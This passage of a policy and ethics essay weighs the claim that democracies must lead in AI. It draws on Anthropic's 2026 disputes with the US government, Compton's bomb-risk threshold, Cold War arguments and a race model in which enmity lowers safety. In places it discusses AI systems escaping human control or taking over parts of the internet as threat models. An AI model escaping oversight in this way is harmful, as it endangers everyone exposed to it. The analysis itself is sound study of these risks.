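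America's other checks have weakened too. V-Dem, a Swedish institute that surveys scholars and country experts, rates countries from 0 to 1 on an index of liberal democracy, which covers elections, civil liberties and limits on the executive. The United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, when it ranked 51st of 179 countries. The drop was about three times as large as any other country's that year. According to V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years.

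These scores stop at the end of 2025 and are the judgments of experts who may share political sympathies. But according to the Pew Research Center, about seven in ten Americans are also dissatisfied with how their democracy works. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* notes that V-Dem still counts the United States as an electoral democracy with free and fair elections, and traces the decline largely to weaker checks on the president. Those are the checks that would matter most between elections if a president had very powerful AI.

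In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei proposes that democracies use AI for defense in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He would completely rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda aimed at a country's own people, and he suggests new laws or even a constitutional amendment to protect civil liberties. He would not completely rule out autonomous weapons or AI advisers on strategy, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. His main fear about these is that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

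His refusal in February followed the same pattern. He rejected domestic surveillance on principle, but he rejected autonomous weapons mainly because today's models are too unreliable, and he offered to help the department improve them. He also said such weapons need oversight that doesn't yet exist. Without that oversight, making the weapons more reliable would answer his main objection but increase the danger of a coup, because they would be more useful to someone trying to seize power.

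### From limited government to people elsewhere

Even if Congress and the courts kept firm control, they would answer only to American voters, and a government can treat its own voters well and foreigners badly. Britain gave most of its men the vote in 1884 while it ruled India without Indians' consent.

Anthropic's limit on surveillance also protects only Americans, and Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. He thinks democracies may use against autocracies the same tools that he would ban at home. He did not claim a right to review what the United States does abroad. The Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic arose partly because an executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a foreign operation. Media reports in the court record link the company's concerns to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was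 a misunderstanding, and Amodei said it had never objected to particular military operations.

The June order showed how an American lead can look from an allied country. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) notes that the order also shut out citizens of allied nations. Americans lost access too, but only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign users. On June 26, the Commerce Department relaxed the order to let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described those it could now supply as American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The government may have had a sound security reason, but people in Canada and Germany lost access because of a decision in which their own governments had no part.

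People outside both camps object to having so little influence. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) argues that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments regulate it. Vashistha, a scholar at Cornell, doesn't speak for any government, but governments have made the same complaint through the United Nations. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven leading international initiatives on governing AI. The General Assembly agreed the next year to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue open to every member state. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. The new bodies can only advise, so they can't control American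 companies.

None of this shows that these countries would rather China led, since a Kenyan might want a say in AI and still prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. Amodei's proposed coalition would offer a share in the benefits, but that share wouldn't give her any say over how much risk the leading country takes.

### Is a flawed democracy still the better holder?

Defenders of the leadership claim can accept most of these criticisms, since premise 4 only compares a democracy with an authoritarian state. They can argue that democracies are more likely to expose and reverse their own abuses, and the disputes of 2026 are good evidence for this. The public knows about Hegseth's threats because Anthropic could publish them and a judge could examine the government's records. Lin wrote that national security "is not a blank check" for punishing critics. Retired officers, former judges, civil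 liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs on Anthropic's side.

Even the decision that Anthropic lost may not last. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because that court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the June order before the government withdrew the order. American voters can also choose a different president in 2028.

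In China, Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma criticized financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Less than two weeks later, the authorities halted the record-breaking share sale of Ant Group, which he controlled, and he largely vanished from public view for months. Lin found that American officials also wanted to make an example of a critic. But Anthropic could sue them, win in one court and keep criticizing them.

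This reply is strong as long as the correction comes in time, as it sometimes did. By April a preliminary ruling had stopped the government from enforcing its wider ban on Claude. But Lin's final judgment took six months, and the appeals court refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's label while it considered the case. It cited an active military conflict and the fact that the financial harm fell on a single company. Judges often defer to the executive in wartime, and an official who believes the free world's survival depends on AI can ask them to treat the race as a kind of war. The leadership claim can therefore weaken the courts its defenders rely on.

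The reply also depends on the courts, the press and elections surviving the abuse. A judge's rulings take effect because officials obey them, so a ruler who had replaced those officials with machines could ignore her. The argument for a lead held by a flawed democracy is therefore strongest if safeguards are already in place when the most dangerous systems arrive. Audits for hidden loyalties and laws against mass surveillance would probably shrink the lead only slightly, because they restrict how people use models more than how fast companies can build them.

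### Loyalty to democracy or to a government

Someone who claims loyalty to democracy may mean loyalty to its principles, for instance that rulers answer to voters, obey courts and tolerate critics, or loyalty to whichever government is in office. Both loyalties usually lead to the same action, as when a developer warns the authorities about a foreign cyberattack. They conflict when a government asks for something that would make that government harder to restrain or remove.

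That happened in February, when Trump accused Anthropic of a "selfishness" that put troops in danger, treating its refusal as disloyalty to the country. Amodei refused partly because he thought AI could in some cases "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) sounded more like the government. He wrote that Anthropic and the department shared a commitment to US national security, and that all the company's future decisions would flow from that commitment. He was trying to calm a quarrel, so the wording may not mean much. But a company that reasoned only from national security would have no grounds to refuse domestic surveillance if Hegseth could show that the surveillance made Americans safer.

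Loyalty to democratic principles doesn't always favor the company. A developer loyal to them would also obey a lawful order he thought foolish, as Anthropic did when it obeyed the June order while objecting in public. His loyalty also doesn't give him the right to choose which wars an elected government may fight.

The distinction also affects whether the leadership claim is an appeal to higher loyalties in Sykes and Matza's strict sense. A developer who would help whoever held power in Washington is simply favoring his nation, even if he says he is supporting democracy. This isn't true of a developer who would welcome a lead held by any well-run democracy and would refuse to help his own government if it tried to escape its voters' control.

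The two developers might behave alike for years, until a president lost an election and refused to leave. By then it could be too late for the first developer to act on his principles. According to Lin's findings, Anthropic cannot switch off a model the government already has, so it could affect the model's behavior only through how it had trained the model and the contract it had signed.

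## Is authoritarian domination as bad as losing control of AI?

A democracy could endanger everyone in gaining its lead, even if it then used that lead well. Premise 5 of the leadership claim holds that preventing an authoritarian lead is worth that extra danger. Whether this is true depends partly on how authoritarian domination compares with losing control of AI. At its worst, loss of control would kill everyone, while domination would leave people alive but unfree, possibly forever. Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb thought for a while that they faced a similar choice, and one of them reportedly gave a figure for the risk he would accept.

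### Compton's threshold

*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) includes an interview with the physicist Hans Bethe about how the worry that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere began. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, so a hot enough bomb might start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton.

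Compton described their talk to the novelist Pearl Buck, who published the interview in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Buck added that Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporizing the earth had been above about three in a million, and that it was slightly lower.

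Compton took the threat of Nazi rule seriously. According to a biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he rejected pacifism, although his mother was a Mennonite, and wanted the United States to enter the war to stop the Nazis from controlling the earth. He was also willing to risk smaller disasters. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) says he approved the first nuclear reactor, under the stands of a Chicago football field, without telling the university's president, who he thought would say no. Destroying Chicago would have been terrible, but people elsewhere would have survived to rebuild it.

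A threshold like Compton's implies a judgment about how bad Nazi rule would be compared with extinction. Suppose that giving up the bomb would have raised the chance of a Nazi victory by one percentage point. Someone who would accept at most three chances in a million of extinction to prevent that increase must think Nazi rule less than one three-thousandth as bad as extinction. If the increase would have been larger, the fraction is even smaller. Compton probably didn't do this arithmetic, and may only have meant that the chance of extinction had to be practically zero.

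There are good reasons to doubt the number. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the Los Alamos analysis gave reasons not to expect a runaway reaction but gave no probability. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and Bethe thought Compton had never seen the calculations. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the science writer Philip Ball wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

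Ball's point casts more doubt on the interview than on whether Compton held the opinion, because any words Buck copied from the memoir would still be Compton's. Kent adds that, as far as he knows, Compton never corrected her, though a false report that Compton had gambled with humanity's future would have damaged his reputation. So Compton probably preferred Nazi rule to a small chance of extinction, but how small is uncertain. Horgan and PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* later added to the confusion by giving the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

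Even three in a million is far too high a risk by the standard Kent proposes. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to an average of 24,000 deaths. British rules for nuclear waste would not allow a risk of killing about five people to exceed one in a million a year. Scaled to the world's population, that limit becomes about one in a million billion a year for killing everyone. But stopping Hitler would have brought much larger benefits than a waste dump does, and Kent accepts that large benefits can justify some risk.

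The benefit had also changed by the time of the test. Germany surrendered in May 1945, so Nazi slavery was no longer the alternative when the first bomb exploded in July. This made no difference to the risk of extinction, because the physicists were by then sure that the air would not burn, but it would have mattered a great deal if they had still been unsure.

PC Gamer reports that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students want AI developers to calculate the chance that an advanced system would escape human control, as the atomic bomb's designers calculated the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. Developers cannot yet do this nearly as well. Bethe could compare the energy a reaction would release with the energy it would lose, but nobody has an equation that predicts the goals of a new AI system, so estimates of the risk from AI rest largely on judgment. Even a 1 percent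 risk would be more than 3,000 times Compton's limit.

### Red or dead

During the Cold War, the choice became Soviet domination or nuclear war. According to a February 1958 passage in *Time* magazine, quoted by Christianity Today, the philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that nuclear disarmament would probably bring Communist domination, but that this was preferable to the prospect of nuclear war. Supporters of this view soon had a slogan, "better red than dead", which their opponents reversed.

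Russell recalls in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* that one opponent, the American philosopher Sidney Hook, thought a world under Russian rule would be so terrible that it would be better for mankind to die out. Russell replied that nobody knows the future, and that if people survived, their descendants might live better than anyone had before. He cited the Mongol empire, where only about a generation separated Genghis Khan's horrible reign from Kublai Khan's admirable one. He conceded that Hook could have found counterexamples.

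Russell's summary leaves out Hook's best point, that nobody had to choose between nuclear war and surrender. Hook (1962) called it "patently absurd" to say that these were the only alternatives, since the balance of terror could continue until both sides disarmed under controls. He also warned that the West might end up "both Red and Dead". Another contributor to the same symposium, *The Cold War and the West* (1962), dismissed both slogans while there were still ways to avoid the choice.

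Events partly supported both arguments. The balance of terror held, as Hook hoped, though partly by luck. Soviet domination of Eastern Europe ended after about 45 years, and many people who had lived under it later voted in free elections, which they could not have done after a nuclear war. Hook's point also applies to AI, since a country that is ahead can slow down without falling behind or seek an agreement. But it offers no guidance if these options fail, and then it matters again which outcome is worse.

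McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, developed the slogan "better red than dead" into an argument. He thought the slogan was too narrow if it meant only that the speaker, or the speaker's country, would rather survive, because people in other countries and everyone who would live later also count. He argued, in outline, that nuclear war would be a much greater evil than Soviet domination for all these people, and that giving up nuclear weapons would reduce the probability of war without raising the probability of domination by a much larger amount. He concluded that unilateral disarmament would be better than deterrence as America practiced it, though some third policy might be better than either.

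To people who say they would rather die than live under tyranny, he replied that war would also kill the many others who would rather live, whereas domination would leave each person able to choose. This argument is persuasive when the tyranny is an ordinary dictatorship, but weaker when it watches its subjects closely enough to take that choice away.

McMahan also asked who would lose from Soviet domination. He thought that life in the Soviet bloc was generally no worse than in many other countries, including some under American domination, and asked whether a dissident would have been better off in Poland or in the Shah's Iran. Similarly, if China used AI to dominate the world, a Canadian would lose more than someone who already lives under a dictator, while both would lose everything if humanity went extinct. An estimate that considers only citizens of democracies therefore overstates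 how bad domination would be for humanity as a whole, compared with extinction.

McMahan's argument is weakest on probabilities. He conceded that deterrence was very likely to prevent Soviet domination, so disarmament could make domination much more likely. He also saw that if nuclear war was already unlikely, disarmament could not reduce the risk of it by much. He therefore had to show that deterrence was dangerous, and pointed to false alarms, first-strike weapons and the spread of nuclear arms to more countries. Similarly, someone who wants to slow AI development has to show that going fast adds a good deal of risk.

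*Immoral Risks* (Lackey 1985) summarizes an argument that Douglas Lackey, another philosopher, had published three years earlier. He estimated that a two-sided nuclear war under deterrence would kill at least 15 times as many people as a one-sided Soviet attack on a disarmed America. Judged by expected deaths, deterrence is therefore better only if war under it is less than one-fifteenth as likely as an attack after disarmament. Lackey didn't believe that deterrence reduced the risk that much.

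The calculation makes clear what a defender of deterrence has to show, but it counts only deaths. A disarmed country might give in to threats without anyone firing a missile, and many of Lackey's readers worried about this kind of blackmail. He says he dealt with it elsewhere in his work. The factor of 15 is also less decisive than it sounds, because deterrence might have made war 15 times less likely than an attack on a disarmed country, and nobody had good enough evidence to say whether it did.

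Gregory Kavka, who wrote one of the replies to Lackey, thought this lack of evidence called for a different method. His *Moral paradoxes of nuclear deterrence* discusses choices in which a great deal is at stake but nobody can reliably calculate expected utilities (the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability). For such choices, he proposed in 1980 that when every option might lead to disaster, and we can tell only which disaster is more likely, we should choose the option least likely to end in any disaster. He thought the Soviets were more likely to attack or dominate a disarmed America than deterrence was to fail, so he favored keeping the weapons.

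Kavka meant his rule for disasters of the same order. It is sensible when they are about equally bad, but otherwise it leads to absurd choices. Under the rule, a patient facing either a 20 percent chance of a broken leg or a 10 percent chance of death would have to choose the risk of death. McMahan would say that nuclear war and Soviet domination differ in this way, because a large enough war could prevent all future generations from existing. So we can't use the rule to determine whether domination is as bad as extinction, because we would first have to decide that the two are at least close.

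### Could domination last forever?

The strongest reason to think authoritarian domination would be about as bad as losing control of AI is that the domination might never end. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do this, and so would a tyranny that nobody could ever escape. A tyranny that lasted for centuries and then fell would not count, however much people suffered under it.

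In a 2008 essay, *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that earlier totalitarian regimes had not lasted partly because leaders died and their successors believed less fervently, as when Nikita Khrushchev followed Joseph Stalin. Another reason was that freer countries could defeat a regime in war or show its subjects a better life. Caplan feared that a world government would leave no freer countries, and that technology could help solve the problem of succession, for instance by keeping a leader alive. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He also suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

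Hook had made part of this case in 1962, when he argued that resistance movements under Hitler could draw hope from countries that were still free or fighting him. But a Communist government with the only nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered rebels, and people would see no sense in fighting on. AI could strengthen both men's arguments. A ruler could train machines to enforce his ideas after his death, so his successors might be unable to soften the regime even if they wanted to. If the ruler's lead in AI were large enough, no foreign army could help his subjects.

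But to rule permanently, the regime would have to defeat or disarm every other nuclear power, keep its leaders from splitting into factions that each commanded their own machines, and keep its AI obedient through many generations of new systems. Someone who doubts that the best American developers can control their AI for ten years has little reason to expect the Chinese Communist Party to control its own for a thousand. The regime might make its AI easier to control by no longer improving it after winning, but then it would have to stop everyone else from improving theirs.

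The regime could also change. China was much less brutal in 1990 than in 1970, though the same party ruled throughout. Russell's argument works best here, because while people are alive, a reformer, a quarrel among the rulers or a technical failure could give them a chance that extinction would rule out.

How much it matters whether a dictatorship is permanent depends on how much weight one gives to people who don't exist yet. Kent offers a crude estimate that if humanity lasted another billion years at about its present size, some 10<sup>17</sup> more people could live. A century of tyranny would affect only about one ten-millionth of them. Someone who counts future people equally should therefore care less about a temporary dictatorship than about extinction, and much more about whether the dictatorship could become permanent. Permanence matters less if one counts only people now alive,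 since a 60-year dictatorship would outlast most of them.

Suppose a permanent dictatorship would be 80 percent as bad as extinction and a temporary one 2 percent as bad. If domination had a 10 percent chance of becoming permanent, it would on average be about 10 percent as bad as extinction, and at a 30 percent chance, about 25 percent as bad. These numbers are invented, and a reader who agrees with Caplan that endless tyranny could be worse than extinction would use a number above 80. But domination is on average much less bad than extinction unless permanence is very likely or even temporary domination is nearly as bad as extinction.

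Losing control of AI might not be permanent either. People could probably recover if a swarm of AI agents took over much of the internet for a month. A fair comparison has to count a recoverable loss of control as less than a full catastrophe, just as it would for recoverable authoritarian domination.

### The break-even point

A simple formula shows how bad domination has to be before racing makes sense. Let *x* be the chance that any developer's AI, American or Chinese, causes a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Let *a* be the chance of authoritarian domination if there is no such catastrophe, and let *D* be how bad domination is as a share of the catastrophe. The expected loss is then

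*x* + (1 − *x*)*aD*.

The factor (1 − *x*) is there because a government that has lost control of its AI can't use it to dominate anyone.

Suppose, for illustration, that *x* and *a* are both 0.10 if the democracies race. If they slow down, *x* falls to 0.05, but *a* rises to 0.30 because China is more likely to take the lead. Racing gives an expected loss of 0.10 + 0.09*D*, and slowing gives 0.05 + 0.285*D*, so racing is better only if *D* is above about 0.26. With these numbers, someone who thinks domination is half as bad as a permanent catastrophe should want to race, while someone who thinks it is a tenth as bad should want to slow down.

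The answer changes a great deal with the probabilities. In every row below, racing means *x* = 0.10 and *a* = 0.10.

| What slowing down does | *x* if slowing | *a* if slowing | Racing is better if *D* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk of catastrophe, triples the risk of domination | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Does not reduce the risk of catastrophe | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Barely reduces the risk of catastrophe | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
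| Greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Halves the risk of catastrophe, adds little risk of domination | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

If slowing down does not reduce *x*, racing is better even if domination would be mild, because slowing down has a drawback and no benefit. This is the best argument for the leadership claim, and its premise could be true. American developers might waste the extra time, or Chinese developers might build the same dangerous systems a little later and take the same risks. But the Chinese Communist Party is protective of its power, so it has a strong motive to keep AI from becoming a rival, although its officials might be afraid to report problems.

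The last row favors slowing down the most. If the lead is long enough to cover most of the delay, *a* hardly rises, and racing makes sense only for someone who thinks domination is almost as bad as extinction. A country with a nine-month lead might be in the last row if it slowed down for three months and in the first if it slowed down for a year.

The formula also clarifies the Cold War arguments. If *D* is 1, the expected loss is the chance that some disaster happens, so Kavka's rule in effect treats the two disasters as equally bad. With the first set of numbers, the total chance of disaster is 19 percent when racing and about 34 percent when slowing, so his rule favors racing. Slowing adds 20 points to *a* and takes only 5 from *x*, and McMahan required the increase not to be much larger than the decrease, so his argument doesn't settle the case on its own. But he also said that a bigger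 exchange could be justified if the greater evil were bad enough, and the break-even point shows how bad it would have to be.

The formula leaves out some things that would mostly count against racing, such as the risk that a frightened rival starts a war. It also leaves out the chance that the winning democracy dominates anyone. If racing added a 5 percent chance that an American president or company used AI to seize lasting power, *a* would be 0.15 when racing, and the first row's break-even point would rise from 0.26 to 0.33. Nor does the formula distinguish harms that people accept from harms that others impose on them, though the people who would bear the risk may have a right to refuse it.

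### How fear of a rival makes a race more dangerous

So far *D* and *x* have been separate numbers, but a high estimate of *D* can raise *x*, because people who think a rival's victory would be terrible will take more risks to prevent it. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this effect.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

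Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore similar to *D*, but not the same, because a rival might win without dominating anyone. If a rival's victory led to domination half the time, and domination were half as bad as a disaster, enmity would be 0.25.

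In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety slightly wins slightly more often, and the more it dislikes a rival's victory, the more it values those extra wins. But cutting safety also makes its own victories more dangerous. The teams settle where the two effects balance, which for *n* teams is a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1 (complete safety). Doubling enmity therefore halves safety, unless *μ*/(*en*) was above 1 to begin with.

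The present contest is more like the case in which all the teams know one another's capabilities, since analysts can test released models. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 in capability and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The second team can catch up by cutting its own safety to 0.3. If enmity is 0.4, the second team values letting the leader win at 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, and values winning at 0.3 too, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If enmity is 0.8, letting the leader win is worth only 0.1, and the second team would rather take the risk. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.25. In general, the leader's safety is its margin divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

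With two teams and *μ* = 0.5, so that cutting corners matters more than skill, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's capability | Everyone knows everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 42% |

The teams in every row differ only in how much they mind losing. Information makes the race more dangerous because a team that sees a rival close behind has to take less care to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found that it is always safest for nobody to know anyone's capability. Governments that publish estimates of the lead could therefore add to the danger, though they also need those estimates to judge how much they can slow down.

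This simple model assumes that the teams choose once, cannot sign an agreement and all have the same enmity. Its percentages are not forecasts. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models a race between two states more directly and also includes enmity among the factors that affect how willing they are to cut corners on safety.

The model does not show that enmity is a mistake, because a high value of *e* is accurate if a rival really would dominate the world. Pretending otherwise would not make the rival less dangerous. The model also supports part of the claim that democracies must lead, since a larger lead lets the leader be safer, provided that the other side does not become more afraid as the lead grows.

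In the example with known capabilities, the leader has to hurry because of the second team's enmity. So if American developers are ahead, how careful they can be depends on how much Beijing fears an American victory. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Washington could start by telling Beijing what it would not do with a decisive lead, and offering some way to check. When Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins", he gives Beijing a reason to cut corners on safety, which makes it harder for American developers to be careful.

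## How much risk to everyone can loyalty to a nation or political system license?

Suppose domination is bad enough to pass the break-even point, so that racing has the better expected outcome. A developer would still need the right to impose the risk on people who haven't agreed to it. People who make the leadership claim often appeal to loyalty to justify this, saying that governments and citizens owe more to their own people than to others. Most of us agree, but it is much less clear that this allows us to put everyone else in danger.

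### The case for loyalty

In a well-known paper, *Is Patriotism a Virtue?*, MacIntyre (1984) defends patriotism but is frank about its dangers. He starts from the opposite view, that to judge morally is to judge as any rational person would, whatever country she was born in. A patriot can reply with three claims. First, people learn morality only in the form a particular community gives it. Second, the goods that justify moral rules are part of that community's life. Third, people are too weak to keep to the rules without neighbors who expect them to. If all three claims are true, someone cut off from his community would lose his grasp of morality, and it would make little sense to treat morality and loyalty as opposed.

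MacIntyre doesn't say the three claims are true. He thinks defenders of impartial morality and defenders of patriotism can each raise a damaging objection to the other's view. One is that patriotism places some of a nation's purposes beyond criticism. The other is that a country needs soldiers who will fight without first checking its cause against a neutral standard, and strict impartiality would produce few of them.

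MacIntyre's patriot doesn't have to obey the government. Adam von Trott, whom the Nazis executed after the 1944 plot against Hitler, was loyal to Germany as a project that began before Hitler and might outlast him. But MacIntyre calls patriotism "a permanent source of moral danger" and concedes that it can require someone to support a national enterprise that is bad for mankind. An AI project that protected one nation while endangering all of humanity would be a clear example.

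But much of the leadership claim isn't patriotism in MacIntyre's sense. He doesn't count as patriots people who support their country because it champions an ideal, such as the politicians who asked for allegiance to the United States because it stood for freedom against communism. People of any nationality have the same reason to support an ideal. Someone in Nairobi could support an American lead for the sake of democracy, but the argument would then depend on what democracy would do for her, and being American would give nobody special permission to put everyone at risk.

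MacIntyre notes that revolutionary states have tended to merge the nation's cause with humanity's. Robespierre announced that the cause of France and the cause of the Rights of Man were the same, and American orators said similar things on the Fourth of July. Speakers who do this can favor their own side as patriots while claiming to act for everyone.

Hurka (1997), in *The justification of national partiality*, asks whether favoring one's nation is more like favoring one's family, which most people approve of, or one's race, which most people condemn. He argues that a shared history of doing good or suffering together gives people reason to care specially about one another, as it does for a married couple. Citizens who have kept up courts and hospitals over generations share such a history, even though most of them have never met. This is a better basis for loyalty than ancestry, but humanity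 has some shared history too, since American and Soviet scientists worked with health workers from dozens of countries to eradicate smallpox.

In *The Limits of National Partiality*, McMahan bases national loyalty on fair play and gratitude. A nation gives its members a language, institutions and much of what makes their lives worth living, so they owe it something in return. He rejects the idea that members should favor one another because of their national character, since many of them lack the admired traits and many foreigners have them.

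Governments have a stronger duty to favor their citizens than citizens have to favor one another, because governments act as their citizens' agents. A defense minister who gave equal weight to every country's security would be failing at her job. But an agent may not do for her clients what they have no right to do themselves. A lawyer should defend her client as well as she can, but she may not bribe a juror. Similarly, if Americans may not endanger Kenyans for their own benefit, they can't authorize their government to do it. *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (Goodin, 1988) describes special duties as coming "over and above" the general duties we have toward people merely because they are people. On this description, a government's duty to its citizens adds to its duties to everyone else rather than replacing them.

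### Feeding your own child first

A parent who has little food may feed her own child before the neighbors' children. Suppose she could earn more by making fireworks in the basement of their apartment building. Her child would eat better, but an explosion might kill every child in the building, including hers. Few people would say her love for her child permits this, although she loves the child just as much in both cases. Making fireworks endangers the other children, whereas feeding her own child first is a failure to help them.

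McMahan finds that partiality counts for less as an act comes closer to causing harm. A parent may buy her child an expensive present even if the money would do more good for poorer children. Most people think she may save her own child's life rather than the lives of two strangers' children. But she may not kill an innocent child, even if that child's organs would save two of her own children. McMahan expects the limits on partiality to be tighter still among fellow citizens, because their ties are weaker than family ties.

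The organ case involves deliberate killing, while AI developers don't intend to lose control of their systems. Pogge gives an example closer to the developers' situation in *Cosmopolitanism*. He accepts that people may be more willing to help a relative than a neighbor, and a compatriot than a foreigner. But he thinks they may not favor those closer to them in this way when they might violate someone's human rights. For example, a driver may not take greater risks with drunk driving abroad on the ground that he endangers only foreigners there. Such a driver doesn't want to kill anyone, but he wrongly gives less weight to the risk to foreigners.

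Pogge rejects the argument, made by philosophers such as Samuel Scheffler and David Miller, that if we owe more to some people, we must owe less to the rest. Suppose you can afford to help only one of two strangers, and may choose either. If one of them, Jane, becomes your friend, you should help her first. But you don't owe the other stranger any less than before, because you were always free to choose Jane. Pogge allows that special ties may sometimes reduce what we owe to strangers, but not when human rights are at stake. In those cases he thinks people should ignore their loyalties altogether, as an official choosing between bids for a public contract must ignore her friends' interests.

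Some defenders of national partiality accept limits on it. Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, balances favor for compatriots against a duty to respect everyone's human rights, which includes not harming them. Davis, in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, argues that fellow citizens have reason to favor one another only in particular contexts or with particular goods. On either view, a government that may put its own citizens first when it spends on hospitals does not necessarily have the same freedom when it exposes people to danger.

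Scheffler's position is more favorable to the leadership claim. He thinks that in ordinary morality, a duty not to harm strangers gives way more easily than a duty not to harm one's family or associates. That may be true of small harms, but showing that a duty not to kill strangers gives way easily would take a much stronger argument.

Other critics doubt that harming people is worse than failing to help them. Daskal (2013), in *Confining Pogge's Analysis of Global Poverty to Genuinely Negative Duties*, discusses the philosopher Joshua Cohen, who thinks that if you could end someone's terrible suffering with little sacrifice, it hardly matters whether you caused it. Pogge replies that killing a child in Mali for $80 is worse than saving $80 by not sponsoring such a child, who then dies. Daskal finds this convincing but admits that it doesn't settle the dispute.

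If an American company's AI escaped control and killed people, the company would have caused their deaths. If the company slowed down and China came to dominate other countries, it would have failed to prevent a wrong that someone else committed. So if causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, a slightly better expected outcome isn't enough to justify racing. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, would reject this distinction and return to the break-even calculation. But most of them count everyone's interests equally, so they can't appeal to loyalty either.

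A developer might also reply that he harms nobody, because the Chinese would otherwise build the same system less carefully. Whether this reply works depends on what we compare his act with. Daskal reports Pogge's example of the segregation laws after the American Civil War. Black Americans were far better off under these laws than under slavery, but the laws still harmed them. Similarly, a developer can wrong people by endangering them, even if a rival would have endangered them more. His reply is much stronger if his racing stops the rival from taking its risk, because if both go ahead, people face two dangers instead of one.

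Most people would let any driver speed to the hospital with a bleeding child, even though speeding endangers other children, and ambulances do it every day. The rule that permits this protects everyone's children at a small risk to each. A parent who speeds to help her own child is therefore not a counterexample, because her permission doesn't depend on her partiality to that child.

### Who may impose a risk?

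Consent is the simplest way to make a risk acceptable, but nobody could drive a car if every pedestrian had a veto. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed instead that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this test, because drivers endanger one another and all of them get to travel. People too poor to own a car have less reason to accept this system, and can reasonably ask for something in return, such as safer crossings.

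In 2007 Hansson and Hélène Hermansson proposed that anyone judging a risk should ask who is exposed to it, who benefits from it and who decides. They were most concerned about cases where these are different people. With frontier AI, a few companies and one or two governments decide, and everyone is exposed. Many people benefit. A Nigerian doctor, for example, can use an American model and might also be safer from authoritarian domination. But most of the profits and military power go to the countries that build the systems. About four in five people live outside the United States and China. They can't vote in American elections, and unlike drivers, they impose no comparable risk in return.

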